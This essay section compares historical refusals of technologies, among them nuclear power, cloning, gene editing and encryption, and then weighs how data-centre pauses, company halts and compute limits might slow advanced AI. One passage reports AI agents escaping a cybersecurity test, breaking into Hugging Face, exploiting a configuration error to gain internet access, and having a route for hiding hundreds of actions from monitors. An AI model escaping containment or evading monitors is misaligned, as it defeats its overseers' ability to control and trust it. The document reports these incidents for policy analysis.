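Americans fought nuclear plants town by town before they fought data centers that way. In 1964 a power company abandoned its plan for a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, after local protests. Such protests grew into a national movement, and by the end of the 1970s companies were starting almost no new reactors. Other attempts to hold back a technology failed completely, so this section compares the methods people used and the obstacles they faced.

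### Nuclear power in the United States

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger argues that safety rules priced nuclear power out of the American market, though Congress never banned it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening the rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Companies finished none of the reactors they began between 1979 and 2012. The next two they finished, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were begun in 2013. Heninger doesn't know whether activists intended to make nuclear power too expensive or whether the commission simply had no reason to care if anyone built plants.

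He estimates that under better rules, using nuclear power instead of coal for a fifth of American electricity would save about $16 billion a year and, through cleaner air, some 20,000 lives. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives and hardly any money. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* puts more weight on competition from solar panels and batteries, which became vastly better after 1980 while nuclear power got no worse. The two explanations overlap, because builders who rarely build a plant don't learn to do it cheaply. South Korean construction costs are about a quarter of American ones, which suggests that physics wasn't the main obstacle.

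France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, but Italians voted against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country closed its four plants. A later Italian government called this a terrible mistake and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. Germany decided that year to close its own plants. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. The same estimate valued the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk at about $0.2 billion.

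American restraint on nuclear power seems to be easing, partly because of AI. C3 Newsmag, an advocacy magazine, reports that Constellation Energy will reopen the Three Mile Island plant and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, and that Amazon is investing in small reactors.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg, asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes or new resistance to antibiotics might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would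 still put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 and began to loosen them within about three years, when no accidents had happened.

Conditions strongly favoured this moratorium. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew each other, and many of the laboratories relied on the same funder. The moratorium lasted only seven months, and nobody had to give up the technology. It is closer to the position of Americans who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe than to the position of those who would never allow it.

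The rules changed how the technology developed. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Harvard researchers took their work to a high-security laboratory in England to satisfy the rules on human DNA. The young company Genentech and its partners made the gene chemically, a method the rules hardly restricted, and produced the insulin first. Patients had the new insulin by 1982, so the precautions cannot have delayed it by much.

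### Cloned and edited babies

Human cloning is a better test of lasting refusal. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland in 1996. After scientists announced her birth the next year, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and many other governments restricted it. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that *Wired* magazine confidently predicted these restrictions would fail. The physicist Richard Seed, who had promised to clone a human, wrote there in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." A 2001 cover story predicted that someone would do it within twelve months, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human.

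Karpf blames the predictions of human cloning on the myth of the lone genius. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. To clone a human, a whole team would have had to deceive its university's ethics board and risk its members' careers on similar odds. It would also have had to do this without public money, and private investors rarely fund research that uncertain.

Difficulty and weak demand surely helped prevent human cloning too. In 2018 Chinese researchers got two cloned monkeys from 79 embryos, a failure rate that few women would accept. The 29 years without a cloned baby also do not show that there will never be one. Even if the chance had been 5% every year, there would have been a 23% chance of seeing none in that time.

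Gene editing provides an example of what Karpf finds so implausible. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the edits on to their children. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, a court found that he had forged documents to get past an ethics review and had tricked doctors into implanting the edited embryos.

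On 30 December 2019 the court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reported that three gene-edited babies had been born and that the court also convicted two colleagues. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies* reported that he was also banned for life from work in reproductive medicine. The rules had not prevented the births, and the public learned of the twins only afterwards. But the punishment was a strong warning to others, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment.

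The refusal now faces commercial pressure. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says she hopes to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the FDA considering such experiments.

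Two of her supporters, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, show how illness can weaken a taboo. Nicole has an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple have tried to find embryos without the mutation but obtained only one, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. They have invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos for research.

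Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that seventy countries prohibit heritable editing by law. Scientists have objected mainly that it is too dangerous, but researchers have now edited embryos much more precisely by changing single letters of DNA. Amander Clark, a biologist who had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier, told Hunt that the new work restores the possibility of using it to treat disease. If people refuse a technology mainly because it is unsafe, every improvement in safety weakens the refusal. Some opponents instead fear a market in enhanced children, and safer editing does not address that objection.

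### Bombs, looms and encryption

Physicists first tried to hold back the atomic bomb by withholding their research. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results on nuclear chain reactions, but a French team published anyway. American journals began to withhold such papers in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet bomb project. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

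Attempts to limit the bomb's spread went better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

Barnett and colleagues describe two clearer failures. Britain banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen in 1774, later extended the ban to other machinery, and lifted it only in 1843. Until 1824 skilled workers also could not legally leave to practise their trade abroad. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned about spinning machines as an apprentice in Derbyshire, sailed to America. By the end of 1790 he had cotton-spinning machinery running in Rhode Island, so the ban had failed in an important respect after sixteen years.

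In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only software with keys of up to 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student used a network of computers to try them until he found the right one, which took eight days. Stronger software was already available abroad, including PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991 and that spread over the internet. In the best-known case, the government investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. In 1993 the government also announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. It promoted the chip but had given up on it by 1996. In January 2000 it dropped most of the export limits.

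Each government used the technology rather than refusing it, and wanted to keep it from others who had never agreed to go without it. These failures are strong evidence that useful knowledge leaks across borders. Like the end of Japan's ban on firearms, they provide little evidence about whether a refusal shared by all the main powers would last.

### Counting the refusals

These cases are too few to show how often refusal works, and people remember some kinds better than others. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas surveys a much longer list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Edward Teller, for example, designed a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". In the early 1990s the American defence research agency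 ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Maas also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Only nine countries have such weapons today, so roughly 70% or more of those programmes produced no lasting arsenal.

He warns that the real number of refusals may be higher. Weapons that nobody built are easier to forget than weapons that a treaty failed to stop, and they may appear only in a footnote or in no record at all. Historians can also wrongly assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked.

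However, the list mixes different kinds of delay. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas is right to count these as delays, but they provide little evidence about whether people can refuse a technology on purpose.

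AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test: it looks for cases in which somebody could have expected large gains from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Its researchers ask the same questions about each promising case, including how much value people gave up and why. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

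AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, at about a thousandth of that cost. Yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them. A board takes the blame if a volunteer dies and gets little credit for lives that a faster trial saves.

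AI Impacts admits a serious doubt about all three, because nobody knows who could have collected the money. If a benefit is spread over the whole world, any single company or country may have stood to gain little of it. Both surveys were also designed to find refusals, so neither can be used to estimate how often refusal succeeds.

AI Impacts looked for cases in which people gave something up to protect others, or because of risks they didn't believe in. In one respect these cases are harder than superintelligence, because a government that thought a superintelligence would kill its own citizens would have a selfish reason to stop.

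The journalist Garrison Lovely argues on Obsolete that history shows technology results from deliberate choices. He is answering Sam Altman, who said in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". Taken literally, Altman's claim is false, since Teller's bomb and several of Maas's other examples were probably possible and did not happen. But it may still be true of the technologies that people want most.

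### Substitutes and quick advantages

Barnett and colleagues make roughly that reply, saying that a technology is easy to restrain when something else does the job about as well for nearly the same price. Countries without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, but nothing replaces nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. They add that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible.

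Most of the cases fit the test. Gene editing has a substitute in embryo screening, which works for most couples, though it has so far failed the Ezras. Recombinant DNA had no substitute for many purposes, and scientists soon went ahead with it. Coal fits less well, because it is a cheap substitute only if one ignores the deaths it causes. The infection trials also fit poorly, because their benefit would have been large and almost immediate. The test fits the cases better if "advantage" means what one company or country can gain for itself, not what everybody would gain together.

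Nuclear weapons gave both the United States and the Soviet Union a substitute for biological weapons, but only the United States gave up its germ-weapons programme. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because America's nuclear weapons already deterred attack. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, but secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

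Non-proliferation is even harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain. Nuclear weapons offer the quick, overwhelming advantage they describe, yet most of the countries that could build them have not. Germany and Japan may have an adequate substitute in an ally's weapons. That explanation works less well for neutral Sweden, which gave up its programme, and not at all for South Africa. Counting every reason for restraint as a substitute would invite Drago's complaint again. But Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody prevented the first bomb, and the first superintelligence may matter far more than how many countries have one later.

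The table compares the cases on five features. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case and result | Advantage to whoever goes ahead | Substitutes | Visibility of violations | Capable actors | Public revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: paused, then regulated | Large, within years | Few | Low | Dozens of laboratories | Moderate |
| Human cloning: refused so far | Small and slow | Other fertility treatment | Low before birth | Few | Strong |
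| Heritable gene editing: refused, with one known breach | Small, except for some families | Embryo screening | Low before birth | Many laboratories | Strong, less so for disease |
| US nuclear power: stalled for 35 years | Moderate and slow | Coal, gas | High | Few companies | Fairly strong |
| Biological weapons: renounced, with Soviet cheating | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons | Low | Many states | Strong |
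| Nuclear weapons: built, but spread limited | Overwhelming and quick | An ally's weapons | High for tests, lower for programmes | Few at first, dozens later | Strong after 1945 |
| British machinery: export ban failed | Large, within years | Hand labour | Low | Many | None |
| US encryption: controls failed | Large and immediate | Weak encryption | Very low | Anyone with a computer | None |

No single feature explains every result, and eight hand-picked cases aren't enough to separate the effects of five causes. The refusal of cloning has not failed, even though cloning is hard to detect. But in both cases where refusal failed completely, hardly anybody thought it was wrong to use the technology. A scientist who clones a baby can expect to lose their career, but smugglers of loom designs faced no such disapproval from the people around them.

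### Where advanced AI falls

On the first feature, advanced AI looks much more like encryption than like cloning. A reader of Heninger's essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objects that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, far sooner than the builder of a nuclear plant. Maas notes on Verfassungsblog that several technologies people gave up still needed long development, with no profitable products along the way. AI has profitable products at every stage except perhaps the last, if the builder cannot control the result.

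Some uses of AGI have substitutes. Narrower systems can do particular jobs, and people already do nearly all the work that an AGI would take over. But companies want AGI because it could be cheaper and faster than people, so human labour is a substitute for AGI in the same way that hand weaving was for the power loom.

Prohibited AI training would be easier to see than a secret germ-weapons laboratory but harder to identify than a reactor. Data centers are large and use a great deal of electricity, but as AI Impacts points out, outsiders may not be able to tell whether one is training an AI or updating a search engine. A finished system is also a file, which a thief or a careless employee could copy as easily as people copied PGP.

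Only a handful of companies can build the most powerful AI systems today, which makes the technology easier to restrict than encryption was in the 1990s. This advantage will not last if the necessary computing keeps getting cheaper. The first atomic bomb also had very few builders, but they still completed it.

Public feeling about superhuman AI is roughly like public feeling about nuclear power. Most Americans oppose building it now, but few seem to regard AI researchers as they regard He Jiankui. That could change after an accident, as public feeling about nuclear power did. Researchers' attitudes also matter. The taboo on geoengineering held while the field was tiny, but after one prominent scientist broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI already has a huge research community whose members have built careers on it, so a taboo would be much harder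 to establish.

AI Impacts raises a difficulty that the five features leave out. With most technologies, the danger grows with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one. A refusal that works nine times out of ten therefore prevents most of the harm. He Jiankui's breach affected three children and their families, and the ban could continue. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a ban on building one would fail at the first breach, unless people could still shut the machine down.

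## Whether refusal could slow or stop advanced AI now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. A month earlier, a protester had gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. No government has adopted the ban, and no company is known to have stopped work because of the statement or the hunger strike.

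Developers need chips, electricity, money and researchers. A refusal slows them only if it cuts off at least one of these.

| Who refuses | What they can withhold | What this can delay | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town or state | Building permits, grid connections | New data centers there | Existing data centers, building elsewhere |
| Employees | Their own work | Projects that need rare skills | Projects that can replace them |
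| Investors | New money | Expansion | Work that customers pay for |
| A company | Its own training and releases | Its next model | Its rivals' models |
| A national government | Legal permission, chips, power | Development on its territory | Development abroad |
| Governments together | Chips and large data centers worldwide | All large training runs | Small hidden projects, better algorithms |

### Texas and the local veto

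Texas has a large share of the country's planned data centers and is the biggest test of a local veto so far. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to join the state's grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, then stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers.

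Only the permit pause has clearly ended, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It lasted eight weeks, until 16 November. By 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the other pause, and the state's utility commission planned to discuss the audit on 17 December.

Public pressure is the most likely cause of both pauses. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) describes how Abbott, who had welcomed the industry, changed his tone before the election as complaints about water, electricity and construction grew. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the audit was only meant to protect his chances. Permits resumed 13 days after he lost to her and more than three weeks before the audit reports were due. The timing fits her accusation but doesn't prove it.

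The pauses stopped less than the headlines suggested. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the last two buildings of a huge campus in Abilene probably came online around 1 November, while both pauses were in force. Some new projects avoid the grid by generating their own power. Activists had protested against SpaceX's data center at Starbase (Fox 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*), but it seems to have received the first permit after the pause. The queue for grid connections stood at 474 gigawatts, but ERCOT had put only 66 gigawatts of it in its top tier, and much of the rest would probably never have been built even without the pauses.

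Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules. She can probably impose one alone, but according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, she doubts she can stop projects the state has already approved. She also needs the legislature to end tax breaks, and Republicans still control its upper house. A bill there with wide support would regulate cooling, water and grid use from September 2027. Rules like these make data centers more expensive but still allow them. That may be all she wants, since she told CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers", as quoted in TechRadar's *‘I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas’*.

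Other states may follow. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, expects pauses in some of the largest markets but not an end to the data center boom. If all of that 41% stopped and none moved elsewhere, companies would need about 3.4 years to add the capacity they had planned to add in two. That would be a real delay, but companies could move some projects and serve fewer customers to protect the training of their next model.

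### Companies that stopped for a while

Security incidents have interrupted more AI training than voters have. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates needs about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

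If a company would otherwise quadruple its training compute every year, which is roughly the recent trend, a 20% overhead sets it back by about seven weeks. The setback doesn't grow in later years, because the overhead stays at 20%.

On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents that OpenAI had told to break out of their restricted environments found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet.

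The more lasting effect was that OpenAI's most advanced models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, describe a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, so outsiders can't be sure how well the fixes work.

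After incidents of its own, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and staying within authorised tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model.

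The replacement is also closer to what Good described. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up new AI development. Investors weren't holding back either. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

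The company pauses show that a company can stop a large training run for days or weeks and survive commercially. They don't show how long a company could hold out against its competitors, because they ended when managers thought they had fixed the fault.

### Employees and the call for a slower pace

Some employees want to slow the whole industry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and employees also signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon's resignation helped bring safety concerns into the mainstream. However, the resignation and the letter together removed only one researcher.

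A strike could do more, because few people know how to carry out the largest training runs. If enough of them stopped working at the same time, they might delay a model by months. They would lose this power as AI systems took over their work. For example, a strike at Anthropic would achieve much less if Claude's share of the research rose from a quarter to nine-tenths.

On 12 September the head of Anthropic joined the call for a slowdown when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want companies to halt training.

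His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Companies can take this step without anyone's permission. The second step is harder because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei admits that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

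Elon Musk also supported Amodei's essay. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from some misuse, but it wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a company with a model that nobody outside had seen.

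In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his five principles is a speed limit on self-improvement, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too. The objection is fair, but a law, unlike a good example, would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

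### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit what the companies may build, so it has not by itself delayed AI development. But auditors might find evidence that later leads to a binding law.

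Trump opposes a slowdown. He answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and later in September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to pass a federal limit.

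China was slower to take the danger seriously, at least in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials at 2024 talks in Switzerland treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. But that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Discussions revived in May 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

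Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

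In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo points out that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report it to the other side.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent also said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

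Neither country has accepted any limit on training, so the dialogue has not yet delayed anything. It could still make a later agreement easier, because competitors need some confidence in each other before they will hold back.

Export controls work against that confidence. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Such controls may slow China down, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to see any American proposal for restraint as a trap. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan in similar terms.

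### Limits on training compute

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks a race for AGI can end in only four ways. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he lists them as follows:

1. The competitors agree to stop, or somebody forces them to.
2. One of them wins and stops the others.
3. They destroy each other's ability to continue.
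4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He expects the last three to lead to war or the loss of human control, so he wants governments to bring about the first.

Aguirre's main tool is a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In his book *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for a model in use. The training limit is about fifty times the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so it would allow very capable systems. He wants separate rules for those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

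Yudkowsky and Soares want a much stricter limit. They suggest that nobody be allowed more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A draft treaty from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4. Countries would have to declare any group of more than 16 advanced chips and let inspectors monitor it. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training.

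Inspectors would begin with the chips, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and require owners to keep it in a declared data center. Inspectors could count the chips there and look for undeclared sites through electricity use, satellite images, purchase records and informants.

They would also have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips should occasionally record the state of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a full account of the training run, and inspectors would repeat only small parts of it to check that the results matched the records. The inspectors would still need some access to secret models.

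The size of a training run determines how easily it can be hidden. An H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 of these chips nearly ten months and use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 chips a month and use about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could use. The smaller run would take five years with 16 chips.

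Aguirre's limit is therefore easier to verify, while the stricter one gives more protection if inspectors can enforce it. Neither would help against a model trained before the treaty and then stolen or published. A treaty would also need a response to countries that refuse to join. Yudkowsky and Soares think its members should be ready, as a last resort, to destroy an illegal data center by force. This might deter some governments, but it could also start a war with a nuclear power.

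### How better algorithms erode a limit

The main weakness of a fixed compute limit is that developers keep learning to achieve the same result with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance fell about threefold a year. Other estimates are much higher, partly because some measure how quickly developers match a result someone else has already achieved.

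Suppose a dangerous system would need 1,000 times the permitted compute when the limit takes effect. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, the gap closes after ln(1,000)/ln(g) years. The last column assumes the limit halves the pace of improvement, so each gain takes twice as long.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gap closes after | If the limit halves the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
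| 6 times | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

A limit would probably slow these gains. Researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which take computing power, and some methods help only in very large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) traced most of the 2012–2023 efficiency gains they could explain to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so under a strict limit developers would have gained less from the switch and might have taken longer to notice the advantage.

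How much a limit would slow the gains is uncertain, and the halved pace in the table is only an illustration. Permitted AI systems could help people look for better methods, and thousands could work at once unless governments also limited the total computing power available for research.

Governments could also lower the limit as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, they would have to cut the limit to a sixth every year to keep the same margin. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ operations would then fall to 10²⁴ in less than four years and to 10²¹ in less than eight. A single H100 can perform 10²¹ operations in a month, so inspectors would have to search offices instead of watching power stations.

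Nobody knows how far efficiency can improve, but the human brain suggests there is plenty of room. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. At that speed, thirty years of life come to about 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty. The comparison is rough and leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, but it suggests that a compute limit alone cannot guarantee safety forever.

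This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well. But a researcher can carry an efficient algorithm in their head, and software crosses borders easily, as encryption did despite export controls. Limits on publication might slow the spread of such algorithms, though inspectors could hardly verify what researchers were thinking about.

Because of this erosion, a compute limit is a poor way to refuse superintelligence permanently, but it is a much better way to delay it. Even in the row for sixteenfold gains, with no slowing of research, the limit lasts two and a half years, longer than the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The limit provides this delay only if nearly every country with enough chips obeys it.

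### What refusal would cost

If one place refuses AI work, the work can move to another. A state that refuses mostly loses jobs and taxes, while a country may also lose its lead to a rival that takes fewer precautions. Amodei therefore insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Without an agreement, a leading country can pause safely only while its lead lasts, which may be a few months.

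Delay may also lead to more deaths. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, and a one-year pause delays that benefit by exactly a year, about 6 million more people would die because of the pause. If every life counts equally and future generations don't count, the pause is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, this threshold rises to about 0.8 points.

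A pause easily passes this test if it reduces the risk by several percentage points. But it may not reduce the risk at all if companies spend it waiting for permission to resume, and then people would have died for nothing. The case for a delay therefore depends on what researchers do with the time.

Enforcement would also give somebody a great deal of power. An authority that could decide who may use advanced chips could favour its own country's companies, spy on research or build a forbidden system itself. Once a handful of chips was enough to break the rules, strict enforcement would be hard without surveillance. Governments could make such abuse harder by requiring several rival countries to approve each large training run and letting all of them inspect the authority's computers. However, one government could then block projects that everyone else considered safe.

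Aguirre's alternative carries a similar danger, since a country that won the race would have to stop all the others and could do so on its own terms. The members of a treaty could at least agree beforehand on how to divide the power to enforce it.

Bostrom warns that progress could also resume abruptly when a pause ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments freeze training for three years, while each year the world's stock of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. When the freeze ends, developers would have 8 times as many chips and algorithms 27 times as efficient, giving them 216 times as much effective compute for training. If effective compute would otherwise have grown twelvefold a year, their first large training run would make more than two years of progress. They would still be behind where they would have been without the freeze, but safety researchers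 would have less time to learn from the models in between.

Governments could avoid most of this jump by raising the limit in small steps and testing the new models after each increase. They could also restrict chip production during the freeze, though manufacturers and their customers would have a strong reason to resist.

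## Whether people can have the cures without superintelligence

One harm of a pause is that patients die waiting for treatments that advanced AI might have found. That harm would be much smaller if a different technology could find the same treatments.

### Changing the order of arrival

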